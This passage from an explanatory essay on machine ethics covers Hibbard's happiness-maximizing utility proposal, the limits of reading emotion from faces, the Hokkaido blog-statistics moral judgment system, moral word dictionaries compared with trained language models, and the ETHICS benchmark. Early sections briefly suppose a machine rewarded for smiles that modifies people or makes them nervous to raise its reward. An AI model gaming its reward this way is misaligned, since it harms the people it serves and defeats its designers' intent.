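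Hibbard demonstrated this with two examples rather than a general proof, and noted that the incentive to keep observing disappears in a world the machine can predict perfectly. The designers also have to describe in advance what the utility is about, as in "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The machine must then match that description to something in the model it has learned, and Hibbard assumed it would have algorithms to do this. A bad match could pick out a doll instead of John Smith, so this assumption leaves Yudkowsky's question about boundaries open.

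In September of that year, Hibbard (2012) conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that the original proposal was wrong because the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still considered Yudkowsky's smiley-face argument mistaken and now called it moot.

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, tried to correct the error with two machines. The first only observes, and learns a model of the world that includes every person's values. The second acts. To evaluate a possible future, it shows that future to its model of each person alive at the start and asks for a rating from 0 to 1. For N people the total is

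utility = [f(rating₁) + f(rating₂) + … + f(rating_N)] / N

where f is a curve that rises most steeply at low ratings, so that helping the worst off counts for more. The ratings come from the values people have at the start. Changing people's values later therefore gains the machine nothing, and leaving later arrivals out of the sum removes any reason to create people who are easy to please.

Yudkowsky's institute gave the paper a prize for AI safety research. Hibbard kept the approach in a book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), and in a 2019 note welcomed its similarity to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* as a vindication. By then Hibbard had given up the fixed recognizer and the reward for visible happiness. The replacement depends on a person's considered judgment of a possible future, which a model of that person predicts.

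### How much a face reveals

Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky questioned the link between faces and feelings. Yudkowsky wrote in his draft, citing Ekman, that people in every known culture show the six basic emotions with the same facial expressions.

*Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research behind that belief. The five authors, who came from psychology, neuroscience and computer science, asked whether people reliably make a given face when they feel the corresponding emotion, whether they make that face only when they feel that emotion, and whether the findings hold across cultures and situations. They concluded that nobody can be sure that a smiling person is happy, a scowling one angry or a frowning one sad.

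The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's lead author, told The Times (2019) that people scowl on average about 25 percent of the time when they are angry. A program that detected every scowl and labeled it anger would have a recall of only about 25 percent. Its precision would also be reduced because, as Barrett told the ACLU of Massachusetts, people also scowl when they are confused, concentrating or have gas. Suppose someone is angry in 100 moments out of 1,000 and scowls in 5 percent of the other 900 (both figures are invented). That person would scowl in 25 angry moments and 45 others, so only about 36 percent of the scowls would indicate anger.

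Barrett and colleagues concluded that an expression is not a "fingerprint" of an emotion, but they did not conclude that faces are meaningless. Happiness may also be one of the easier emotions to read. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analyzed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotion categories. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. This is mildly encouraging for a happiness recognizer, but actors pose for an audience, and people judged the same photographs differently when they could also read the scenarios.

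A recognizer trained on one society's emotion labels might also misread people in another, even if it reproduced those labels accurately. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two studies that found little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania perceive emotions in faces in a universal way. The results fit the idea that people learn from their culture how to interpret a face.

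People smile out of politeness and nervousness as well as joy, so a program that measures happiness by smiles will sometimes be wrong. A machine rewarded for smiles could exploit this error by making people nervous.

Companies nevertheless sell or test emotion-reading software for hiring, surveillance and market research. Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Breaking the prohibition can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the act's preamble, lawmakers justified the prohibition by citing the limited reliability, specificity and generalizability of such systems, the three properties that Barrett and colleagues had examined. The prohibition covers inferences from biometric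 data such as faces and voices but, under the European Commission's guidelines, not inferences drawn only from what people write.

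## The Hokkaido system: judging acts by the emotion words around them

Rzepka and Araki, computer scientists at Hokkaido University, spent more than ten years turning their 2005 proposal into working programs. With several colleagues, they built a series of versions that classified acts as good, bad or ambiguous, and compared the results with human ratings. The acts ranged from eating bread to causing a war.

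### A safety valve built from statistics

The idea grew out of Rzepka and Araki's attempt to give a chatbot a personality without writing one by hand. They tried to calculate the habits of the average Japanese internet user, and the resulting persona, "Mr. Internet", wore jeans and T-shirts and liked beer because most users did. In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?* (2005), they then proposed the same sort of averaging as a "safety valve" for household robots. They thought it would be too difficult for a robot to understand the verb "harm", as Asimov's laws require, but it could look up how people usually feel about something and what they usually do.

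For feelings, they defined a score named Positiveness:

Positiveness = (disliked + 1.3 × hated) / (liked + 1.3 × loved)

Each word in the formula stands for the number of times the program finds people using it about the thing being judged. The factor of 1.3 gives "hated" and "loved" more weight than "disliked" and "liked". If a search finds 30 uses of "disliked", 10 of "hated", 60 of "liked" and 20 of "loved", the score is (30 + 13) / (60 + 26), or 0.5.

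The printed formula has the negative words on top, so the score falls as people like the thing more. With 60 uses of "disliked", 20 of "hated", 30 of "liked" and 10 of "loved", Positiveness would be 2. In the rest of the paper, however, a low score means trouble, and the robot should act when Positiveness drops. The formula is most likely a misprint. With the positive words on top, the same counts give 0.5. In either version, four opinions can produce the same score as four million, and there is no score if the bottom count is zero.

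For habits, the robot would measure "Usualness", how often a combination of words occurs, and treat combinations that never occur as abnormal. Rzepka and Araki found about 40.9 times as much on the web about what to do with a cut finger as about what to do when one rules the world. They suggested that a robot could use a frequency threshold to ignore peculiar plans. This might well keep a kitchen robot from making political plans, but frequency is a poor guide to right and wrong, because lying is common and giving a kidney to a stranger is very rare.

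Rzepka and Araki did not test any moral verdicts in 2005, but they noticed that escaping is neutral by itself and bad as part of a robbery. They also noticed that Japanese has several "if" forms that connect an act with what follows it, and they built the later versions of the system on those forms.

### From an act to a verdict

In *The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances* (2009), Rzepka, Masui and Araki began to search for the consequences of acts. They wanted to build a toy robot that would listen to children and advise them. People who write "if you steal money" tend to go on to mention anger, shame or prison, so a program could learn that theft is bad without anyone writing a rule about it.

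Rzepka and Araki (2015), in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, described the most careful version of the program. It works in five steps:

1. The program receives a short Japanese phrase, such as "stealing money", and splits it into a noun, a particle and a verb.
2. It puts the verb into 15 forms that mean roughly "if", "when", "because" or "after" someone steals money.
3. It searches for each form in 5.5 billion words of posts from the Japanese blog service Ameba, and collects up to 100 passages per form.
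4. It looks in those passages for words from two lexicons, one of emotions and one of social consequences, and counts the positive and negative matches.
5. If less than a third of the matches are positive, the verdict is "bad". If more than two thirds are positive, it is "good". Anything in between is "ambiguous".

The emotion lexicon came from Akira Nakamura, who had spent decades collecting emotional words and phrases from Japanese literature. Nakamura sorted them into ten emotions. Joy, fondness and relief are positive, while anger, gloom, fear, shame and dislike are negative. Excitement and surprise can be either. The entries include plain words such as "happy" and idioms such as "one's heart is dancing". *Machine Moral Development* (Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2010) gives the number of entries as 2,100, though the group's other papers give 1,677. Rzepka and Araki preferred this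 scheme to Western ones because they thought it suited Japanese better.

The group wrote the second lexicon itself, taking its inspiration from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. In Kohlberg's theory, children first judge an act by whether it brings punishment, and then by what they gain from it. Later they care about approval and the law, and some people eventually reason from principles. The lexicon has five pairs of categories:

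| Positive | Entries | Negative | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 18 | Reprimands | 33 |
| Awards | 25 | Penalties | 15 |
| Society's approval | 8 | Society's disapproval | 8 |
| Legal | 8 | Illegal | 8 |
| Forgivable | 6 | Unforgivable | 5 |

These 134 entries cover the early stages of Kohlberg's theory much better than the last stage. Komuda and colleagues knew the risk of reasoning from punishments. They imagined a child who is grounded for a day for killing a hamster and for a week for eating sweets before dinner. The child will conclude that eating the sweets was worse, and a program that counts words for punishment ranks the two acts the same way. They also pointed out that assassins get paid, and they hoped to add the motives and intentions of the person acting.

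Their example of a successful search was "stealing money". At the time, the program used five "if" forms and the search engine Yahoo Japan. It found nine emotion words, five of which expressed sadness or anger. Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) later gave a rule for turning such counts into a verdict. The program takes the most frequent category if it makes up more than half of the matches. If not, it takes the top two categories if they make up more than half together, and otherwise the top three. It judges the act bad if more than two thirds of the chosen categories are negative, and good if more than two thirds are positive. It gives no verdict if there are fewer than three matches. For "stealing money", sadness and anger together make up more than half of the matches (five of nine), and both are negative, so the act is judged bad.

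The same rule gives stranger results for some other searches from 2010. For "deceiving somebody", the program found 12 words of joy and 10 of fear among 37 matches. Together these make up 59 percent of the matches, but one category is positive and the other negative, so the verdict is "ambiguous". For "killing 3 people", the program found only five emotion words. Anger came first with two and joy second with one, so this verdict is also "ambiguous". Komuda and colleagues suspected that the joy came from reviews of video games in which players do better by shooting more enemies.

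### The 2012 test

In *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment*, Rzepka and Araki (2012) compared the judgments of several versions of the program with people's opinions. They took acts from textbooks of applied ethics and added similar but less troubling ones, such as eating a cow alongside killing one. Seven Japanese raters, six men and one woman aged 22 to 29, scored 72 acts from −5 (most unethical) to +5 (most ethical). Acts with an average score below −2.5 counted as bad, those above +2.5 as good, and the rest, about 30 percent, as ambiguous.

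| Version of the program | Verdicts that matched the raters |
|---|---|
| Yahoo Japan, "if" forms, both lexicons | 55.1% |
| The same, but only for acts that the blog search also matched | 62.5% |
| Blog search, verb stems, social consequences only | 70.3% |
| Blog search, verb stems, 145 common emotion expressions | 77% |
| Blog search, verb stems, all 1,677 emotion expressions | 40.7% |

The last two rows differ only in the size of the dictionary. When Rzepka and Araki removed 1,532 old and rare expressions, accuracy nearly doubled and the average time per act fell from 40.3 seconds to 7.1. An expression from a classic novel can mean something else in a blog post, or occur inside an unrelated word, so a larger dictionary can make the verdicts worse. The choice of words affected accuracy more than anything else in the table. Rzepka and Araki compared all these settings on one set of acts,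 so the best figure probably slightly overstates the program's accuracy.

The table also undermines the original reasoning about consequences, because the versions that scored 70.3 and 77 percent did not use "if" forms. When Komuda and colleagues tried those forms in the blog collection, they got consequences for only 6 acts, because the collection is much smaller than the web. So they cut each verb to its stem and accepted any passage that contained the phrase. This search finds emotion words near a mention of the act, whether those words describe its consequences, its causes or something else in the passage.

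The program's accuracy figures cover only the acts for which it found enough text. In *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus*, Rzepka and Araki reported a precision of 78.2 percent and an F1 of 0.52 for emotional consequences on a list of 127 phrases, which imply a recall of only about 39 percent. Komuda and colleagues accepted low recall for a program that talks with people, since ignoring an immoral remark is more natural in conversation than misjudging a harmless one. That is sensible for a chatbot, but a robot would need another rule for deciding whether to perform the many acts on which it has no verdict.

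Rzepka and Araki also tried to extract the quantities that Jeremy's user had to type in. An intensifier such as "very" added 0.5 to a match, and a word such as "a bit" subtracted 0.5. Another module converted time expressions into days, so "from morning till evening" became 0.4582, or about 11 hours. They hoped to calculate all seven of Bentham's measures of pleasure and pain this way, but they had not agreed on how the nearness of a pleasure should change the score.

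### The 2015 test

The 2015 version brought back the "if" forms and counted a lexicon word only when it came after the verb. Without this rule, a sentence about a man who was unhappy for years until he married a nice girl would count against marrying a nice girl. The program also skipped a sentence if the part containing the lexicon word was negated. An earlier, cruder filter had discarded every sentence with a negation in it, which made the results clearly worse. The 2015 version also counted identical sentences from one blog entry only once.

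Rzepka and Araki compared this version with the earlier one on 68 acts. This version had a slightly lower F1 score, 0.445 against 0.467. But the number of acts that the program called good and the raters called bad, or the reverse, fell from 6 to 2. Neither of those 2 was among the earlier 6.

The drop from 6 to 2 matters because an opposite verdict is the most dangerous kind of mistake, but a program could avoid opposite verdicts entirely by calling every act ambiguous. Full agreement earned one point, a near miss (such as "ambiguous" for an act that the raters called bad) earned half a point, and an opposite verdict earned none. If 30 percent of the acts were ambiguous, a program that always answered "ambiguous" would average 0.65 points per act without using any blog text. Rzepka and Araki found that widening the ambiguous range reduced opposite verdicts, but their best precision came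 from a narrower range, with the limits at 40 and 60 percent instead of one third and two thirds.

They also asked two students to invent more acts, which brought the total to 207. Some of the new acts were of little use. For example, one student, apparently inspired by "driving a car" and "eating a cow", contributed "eating a car", for which a blog search would find very few results.

### A war, some pets and a president

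In one of the two opposite verdicts, the program judged "preventing a war" to be bad. It had found few sentences about this, and one of them decided the verdict. In that sentence, a blogger had written that to prevent wars, it is not enough to tell children that war is a misery and a tragedy. The program counted "misery" and "tragedy" as negative consequences of preventing a war, although they describe the war itself. It had searched for the Japanese form *tame*, which can mean "because" but here meant "in order to", so the sentence didn't concern consequences.

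Rzepka and Araki suggested ignoring sentences with quotations and checking each "if" form separately. These changes would have removed this sentence, but not one such as "If we prevent the war, we will spare our children misery and tragedy", which contains no quotation and has both negative words after the verb. The same problem affects any act meant to stop something bad, because people have to mention the bad thing to explain why the act is good.

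More text would not necessarily help. Rzepka and Araki argued in *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self* (2014) that language-processing errors matter less when a program has millions of sentences. This is true of random errors, which tend to cancel out. But suppose seven out of ten emotion words in posts about preventing wars describe the wars rather than their prevention. About 70 percent of matches would then be negative whether the program used ten posts or ten million, and the larger sample would only make the wrong verdict more stable.

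The other opposite verdict was on "preventing conception". Most of the bloggers who described the consequences were writing about their pets, while the raters had presumably been thinking of people. To avoid this, the program would need to identify who did the act and to whom. In 2009, Rzepka and colleagues had tried to identify the kind of actor by searching the web for phrases such as "A has lied", which suggests a person, and "to keep A", which suggests an animal. The method was right for 90 percent of animals, but for only 70 percent of things and 60 percent of humans. Rzepka and Araki noted that even perfect sorting would not be enough, because people value their own mothers differently from strangers.

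The program produced no verdict on "killing a president" because none of the sentences it found contained a lexicon word. Bloggers are unlikely to describe doing this themselves, and someone who mentions an assassination may see no need to add that it was wrong. Rzepka and Araki proposed searching for synonyms, or using phrases from the retrieved sentences as new searches. Either method could find more text, but the raters didn't need first-hand accounts because they could apply what they already knew about killing.

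The method had an advantage over simpler uses of word lists because it searched for whole phrases. A filter that looks only for "killing" would flag "killing time" and "killing germs". Rzepka and Araki's program could look up what usually happens when people kill time and find that nobody gets hurt.

### Ninety-four percent on praiseworthy acts

In 2016, Rzepka, Matsumoto and Araki reported the group's highest figure, 94 percent agreement with people, in *Praiseworthy Act Recognition Using Web-based Knowledge and Semantic Categories*. They wanted a companion robot to compliment people at the right times, such as after they pass an exam. The program again searched the blogs for what follows an act, then only had to classify the act as worth praising or not.

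This task was easier than the earlier ones in several ways. The program had no "ambiguous" option, so a simple majority of matches decided the verdict. Three people made up the 64 test acts after seeing examples. By design, 32 deserved praise, such as helping someone, and 32 did not, such as breaking a promise, so guessing would have been right half the time. The program also gave no verdict on 14 acts. It was right on 47 of the other 50, which is 94 percent of its verdicts but 73 percent of the whole list.

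Rzepka and colleagues got some of the improvement by adjusting the program to the acts on which they tested it. They took sentences about the acts that people had labeled, counted which kinds of words occurred more often near praiseworthy acts, and gave those kinds extra weight. They then tried several combinations of weights and kept the most accurate. In that combination, words for planning and specialist jobs counted in favor of an act, and words for birds counted against it. It's hard to see why birds would make an act less praiseworthy, so this was probably an accident of the sample. Without such weights, the best result was 90.9 percent, or 40 correct verdicts out of 44.

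A second test used acts that a program had assembled from common verbs and nouns. The three judges labeled 119 of these acts, and Rzepka and colleagues kept only the 54 on which the judges agreed sufficiently. The system's best score on those 54 was 85.2 percent. One version, which used a large lexicon built by statistical methods, failed to classify regretting one's sins as praiseworthy. Rzepka and colleagues blamed noise in the lexicon, but even a perfectly accurate lexicon could lead to the same mistake, because regret is unpleasant even when it is the right thing to feel.

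### Whether most people are right

Even a program that interpreted every blog post perfectly could only identify what bloggers feel. To judge right and wrong from those feelings, Rzepka and Araki assumed that the majority is usually correct. In 2005 they presented this as a hypothesis that was perhaps not perfect, but that they would keep as long as it worked.

They defended it partly by arguing that the rules would otherwise come from a few philosophers or programmers, and asked whether machines "imitating millions not few" would be safer. They also argued that most people behave ethically without studying ethics, just as children learn to speak without studying grammar. In *Bacteria Lingualis in The Knowledge Soup*, Rzepka, Komuda and Araki (2009) also presumed that most people follow the Golden Rule. They described their project as an attempt to develop what Yudkowsky had named Friendly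 AI, and cited the chapter in which he attacked Hibbard's smile recognizer.

To support this, Komuda and colleagues quoted the seventeenth-century clergyman Jeremy Taylor, who wrote that conscience is, in most people, "an anticipation of the opinions of others". If so, a program that predicts other people's opinions already does much of what a conscience does. By 2014, Rzepka and Araki were also appealing to Jonathan Haidt's theory that people reach moral verdicts through quick feelings and find reasons for them afterwards. They argued that people are usually right when they judge others, even if their explanations are wrong. A program should therefore copy the verdicts and can ignore the explanations.

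The system also had practical safeguards. The two-thirds rule kept a robot from acting on a narrow majority. The program could explain a judgment by showing the sentences it had found and how the votes were divided, so a person could see, for example, that the case against preventing a war depended on one remark about children.

In the same 2014 paper, Rzepka and Araki listed doubts about their own assumption. A crowd can be less wise than its members when a charismatic person influences it. Anonymous bloggers may not represent society. Many people can share a delusion, such as a conspiracy theory. Cultures disagree, and the paper's example was Osama bin Laden, a hero to some groups. Rzepka and Araki could not decide whether a safe machine should ever lie, since a lie can save someone from a murderer but can also protect a criminal from the police. They also worried that users might deceive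 a robot, for instance by telling a vacuum cleaner that dust is called "people".

The Hokkaido researchers planned to check the crowd's beliefs against highly cited research papers and to compare blogs in several languages. Rzepka, Li and Araki (2018), in *First Trials with Culture-Dependent Moral Commonsense Acquisition*, began to extend the system to English and Chinese, partly to test whether a machine could acquire universal ethical rules. These are reasonable ways to catch false beliefs and local customs, but neither would catch a moral error that most cultures share. Slavery was once legal and accepted across much of the world, and a program comparing slaveholders' writings in several languages would have found broad agreement that it was acceptable.

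Another problem is whose feelings the program counts. People who write about an act have often done it themselves and may have enjoyed it, which could explain some of the joy around "deceiving somebody". Komuda and colleagues tried to account for this by also searching for the victim's side. But for "being deceived", the program found 25 words of joy and only 17 of sadness among 61 matches. Some of those affected, such as pigs, can't write at all, and the leading emotion for "eating a pork" (the list's wording) was joy.

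The majority assumption is fairly safe for many household decisions. Nearly everyone agrees that a robot should not steal coffee or hit a child, and a robot that followed the majority on such things would do better than one with no guidance. The assumption is weak in disputed cases and where prejudices are shared, which is where people would most want a second opinion. Komuda and colleagues argued that machine ethics should describe what people consider right instead of waiting for philosophers to settle what is right. This is a workable research program, but it produces predictions of what people will consider right.

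The tests could not reveal the difference, because they also took an average of opinions as the correct answer. If the program had agreed with the raters on all 72 acts in 2012, that would have shown only that it could predict the views of seven young Japanese adults, not that those views were right or even that most Japanese people shared them.

Rzepka later worked with labels that people had given to the acts directly, so there was no need to guess opinions from nearby emotion words. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025), in *JETHICS*, collected about 78,000 Japanese examples from paid online workers and kept those on which most of the three or four checkers agreed. OpenAI's 2024 language model GPT-4o matched the workers' answers on 94.3 percent of the commonsense examples but averaged 71.3 percent across all categories. It wrongly condemned, for example, "shopping without leaving any child in the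 car in midsummer".

Some of the other disagreements concerned manners. The workers considered it unacceptable to sing a children's cartoon theme at a tearful graduation, or to cook garlic for a daughter who is about to go on a date. A majority can disapprove of an act without thinking it seriously wrong, but a single "unacceptable" label puts cooking garlic in the same category as theft. Takeshita and Rzepka warned that their labels do not establish which acts are morally right. They wrote that agreement among three or four workers could not settle that, even if the agreement of everyone in a society could.

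## Dictionaries of moral words compared with models that read whole sentences

The Hokkaido researchers mostly compared versions of their own program with one another. Showing that word lists underperformed requires testing them and a different method on the same texts, with the same labels. Researchers have done this several times for one family of lexicons, the moral foundations dictionaries, on the fairly modest task of recognizing which moral concerns a text expresses. Judging whether an act is right is harder, and by 2020 most of the work on it used programs that read whole sentences.

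### How the dictionaries work

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt developed with other psychologists, groups moral intuitions under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek introduced the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) in 2009. They chose its words from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues, and first used it to compare the sermons of Unitarian and Baptist congregations.

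*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how programs score text with the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD). The MFD has 325 entries, many of them only the beginnings of words, so "venerat" covers both "venerated" and "veneration". The entries expand to 591 full words. A second version, MFD 2.0, has 2,104 words. A program counts the words in a text that are listed under each moral foundation, then divides each count by the length of the text. A loyalty score of 0.05 means that 5 percent of the words are on the loyalty list. The score doesn't measure whether the writer is loyal or whether loyalty would be right in the situation described.

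The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) of 2021 replaced the experts with a crowd. Its makers argued that moral intuitions are fast and vary between people, so a few specialists thinking carefully about isolated words would miss many of them. They recruited 854 people online and gave them news articles to read. For each article, a reader was randomly assigned one foundation and highlighted the parts that expressed it. Each word then got a weight for each foundation:

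weight = (times readers highlighted the word for that foundation) / (times readers assigned that foundation saw the word)

The dictionary gives each of its 3,270 words five weights. If readers looking for care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its care weight would be 0.8. The actual care weight of "suffer" is 0.32. A text's score for a foundation is the average weight, for that foundation, of the listed words in it.

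A word's weight is the share of its occurrences that readers included in a highlighted passage. It doesn't measure how bad suffering is. Because readers highlighted whole passages, ordinary words got high weights too. The top words for care include "tortured" and "cruel" but also "pocket" and "drivers". The articles date from November 2016 to January 2017, and "swamp" and "rigged" are among the top words for sanctity, presumably because of the American election campaign.

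Scores from the two dictionaries are not interchangeable. Suppose a post of 100 words contains one word that both dictionaries list under care, with an eMFD weight of 0.32. The MFD gives the post 0.01 for care and the eMFD gives it 0.32. If the word occurs three times, the MFD score triples and the eMFD score stays the same.

The eMFD also separates virtues from vices, using VADER, a sentiment program for social media. Each word received the average VADER score of the highlighted passages it came from, so whether it counts as virtuous depends on how positive those passages sounded. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which covers models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, still uses this method. It treats eMFD words with sentiment above +0.05 as virtues and those below −0.05 as vices, the same cutoffs that VADER uses for positive and negative text.

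Unlike plain word counting, the software released with the eMFD can parse a sentence and record, for example, who condemned whom. But the standard score doesn't use this information, and neither do the comparisons that follow.

### The same texts, scored by different methods

Nguyen and colleagues combined 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labeled with moral foundations, and set aside a tenth for testing. They used the rest to train Mformer, which consists of five copies of the language model RoBERTa, one for each foundation. RoBERTa's representation of a word depends on the words around it, so "kill" is represented differently in "kill time" and "kill people".

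The comparison used AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen text with the label higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

| Foundation | MFD | MFD 2.0 | eMFD | Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Care | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Fairness | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Loyalty | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
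| Sanctity | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

The dictionaries did better than chance, but not by much. Another result in the same paper suggests that context explains only part of the gap between them and Mformer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on word counts alone, with a vocabulary of 12,586 words. This model ignores word order just as the dictionaries do, but it learned the value of each word from labeled examples. It reached 0.75 for authority, 0.76 for loyalty and 0.71 for sanctity. For those three foundations, learning better word values closed about half the gap or more, and Mformer's reading of context, along with everything RoBERTa had learned beforehand, accounted for the rest.

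This comparison somewhat favors the trained models, since their training and test texts came from the same sources. But Mformer also outperformed the dictionaries on four collections it had not been trained on. On one of these, a set of short everyday rules, the dictionaries were often only slightly better than chance.

A dictionary can mislabel a post because of a single word. In one Reddit post, the writer has given up on a sister who is addicted to methamphetamine and "refuses" to let anyone help. MFD 2.0 lists "refuses" under authority, so it labels the whole post, about 140 words long, as being about authority. The dictionary also lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care. In 6,800 posts about families, those mentioning fathers therefore scored higher on authority and those mentioning mothers scored higher on care, whatever the parents had done. Mformer's scores did not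 differ significantly between the two groups.

The dictionaries also differ in which words they include. Fewer than half of the MFD's words are in MFD 2.0, and 89.5 percent of the eMFD's words are in neither. A study's conclusions can therefore depend on which tool it uses. An earlier study used MFD 2.0 on Reddit posts about family and marriage and found that every foundation except fairness was prominent. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, only loyalty stood out, and the results also changed for most of the study's 47 topics.

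In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) set a harder task, with separate labels for the virtue and the vice of each foundation. The lexicon they tested, MoralStrength, is an enlarged version of the MFD. It averaged an F1 of 0.26 across the ten labels. GPT-4, given instructions but no examples, averaged 0.31, and the best version of MoralBERT, a smaller model trained for the task, averaged 0.48. The lexicon beat GPT-4 on four of the ten labels, and it beat both models on degradation, the vice of the sanctity foundation.

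MoralBERT's advantage also depended on being tested on text similar to its training data. When Preniqi and colleagues trained it on Twitter and Reddit and tested it on Facebook posts about vaccination, its F1 fell to 0.24, while GPT-4 scored 0.25. Some of the labels also depended on a word list. The Reddit labels didn't distinguish virtues from vices, so the researchers used scores from VADER, a sentiment word list, to tell them apart.

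### Large language models as readers of moral text

Large language models can label a text from written instructions alone, but two papers from the summer of 2025 reached almost opposite conclusions about how well they do it. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) found that the models were fairly good at detecting moral content in general but missed most expressions of loyalty and sanctity. In a collection of Reddit comments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5 percent of the sanctity cases and had an F1 score of 0.33 for that category, against 0.44 for a much smaller model trained on the task. A month later, *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), by the same two researchers, reported that Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 7.9 percent of the sanctity cases in the same collection.

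Most of the difference probably comes from how the two papers decided which labels were correct. The first counted a foundation as present if even one annotator had marked it, so a model could be penalized for missing a foundation that only one person had marked. The second estimated how reliable each annotator was and calculated the most probable label from all the marks. Against those labels, the language models missed 19.4 percent of cases on average and human annotators missed 52.7 percent, although the models raised more false alarms (16.1 percent against 10.1). The models typically ranked among the best quarter of annotators. An F1 score for moral language is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how disagreements between annotators were settled.

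In *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), asking the model one question about all five moral foundations worked much better than asking five separate questions. On the Reddit comments, the single question raised the F1 score for authority from 0.21 to 0.43. Adding words from moral lexicons to the instructions brought no significant improvement.

Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, had more success with a dictionary by building it into a trained model. Their system, CHARM, adapts a language model with eight billion parameters and gives it scores from eMACDscore, a program that looks for seven kinds of cooperation, such as family duty and respect for property. Malik, Youk and colleagues describe the dictionary behind those scores, which is also crowd-built, in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*. Without the dictionary scores, CHARM's F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.43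 on debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on short descriptions of wrongdoing. So a word list that would classify text poorly by itself can still help a model that reads the whole sentence.

No method scored best on every dataset in Fu and Rizoiu's tests. On news sentences, CHARM had an AUC of 0.83, Mformer 0.72 and MoVa's method 0.68. On the descriptions of wrongdoing, the best F1 (0.79) came from Qwen-32B-Instruct, a general model with no training for the task. But Qwen's AUC was only 0.64 on the tweets, 0.55 on the news and 0.63 on the Reddit comments. The eMFD had scored about the same on Nguyen and colleagues' mixture of these three sources, so reading whole sentences doesn't guarantee a better result than counting words. The dictionaries clearly underperformed models trained on labeled examples. Whether they also underperform models that only receive instructions depends on the model,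 the instructions and the labels used for scoring.

### The Moral Choice Machine

These systems all detect moral concerns, but none of them determines whether an act is acceptable. In 2019, Sophie Jentzsch, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues tried to do this with the Moral Choice Machine, which needs neither a moral dictionary nor labeled acts.

The machine uses sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained program assigns to a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The machine embeds a question, such as "Should I kill people?", and two possible answers, "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". It then calculates

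moral score = similarity(question, "yes" answer) − similarity(question, "no" answer)

and averages the result over several wordings of the question. With invented similarities of 0.42 for "yes" and 0.47 for "no", the score is −0.05, and the machine counts the act as something one should not do.

Because the machine embeds the whole question, it could rate killing time as acceptable and killing people as wrong, and it could distinguish eating from eating dirt. In a 2020 follow-up, Schramowski and colleagues trained versions of it on books and news from different periods, the oldest from the sixteenth century, and tracked how scores for various acts changed. Tracking such changes is a reasonable use of the method because the score reflects associations in the training text.

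When the machine scored acts, it had a weakness familiar from sentiment scores. Adding friendly adjectives to the people being harmed moved its score toward approval, though a reader would think harming sweet and lovely people is, if anything, worse. This happened because similarity between embeddings depends on a sentence's overall tone as well as on what happens in it, and pleasant words make a question more similar to a "yes".

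### ETHICS and its word-averaging baseline

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has five parts. In the commonsense part, a model predicts whether the narrator of a scenario did something clearly wrong. In the justice and deontology parts, it predicts whether a reason or an excuse is reasonable. In the virtue part, it predicts whether a character trait fits a person's behavior, and in the utilitarian part, which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it.

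One baseline from Hendrycks and colleagues represents a text by the average of its word embeddings. These embeddings contain far more information than a lexicon's single value per word, and the program also learned from the benchmark's training examples. But an average ignores word order, so the baseline is still a bag-of-words method. The table gives percentages on the ordinary test, then on a "hard" test from which they removed examples solvable from simple cues.

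| Method | Commonsense | Justice | Deontology | Virtue | Utilitarian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 / 50.0 | 6.3 / 6.3 | 6.3 / 6.3 | 8.2 / 8.2 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 24.2 / 24.2 |
| Word averaging | 62.9 / 44.0 | 10.3 / 6.6 | 18.2 / 9.7 | 8.5 / 8.1 | 67.9 / 42.6 | 33.5 / 22.2 |
| GPT-3, a few examples | 73.3 / 66.0 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 15.9 / 9.5 | 18.2 / 9.5 | 73.7 / 64.8 | 39.3 / 32.3 |
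| RoBERTa-large, trained | 90.4 / 63.4 | 56.7 / 38.0 | 60.3 / 30.8 | 53.0 / 25.5 | 79.5 / 62.9 | 68.0 / 44.1 |
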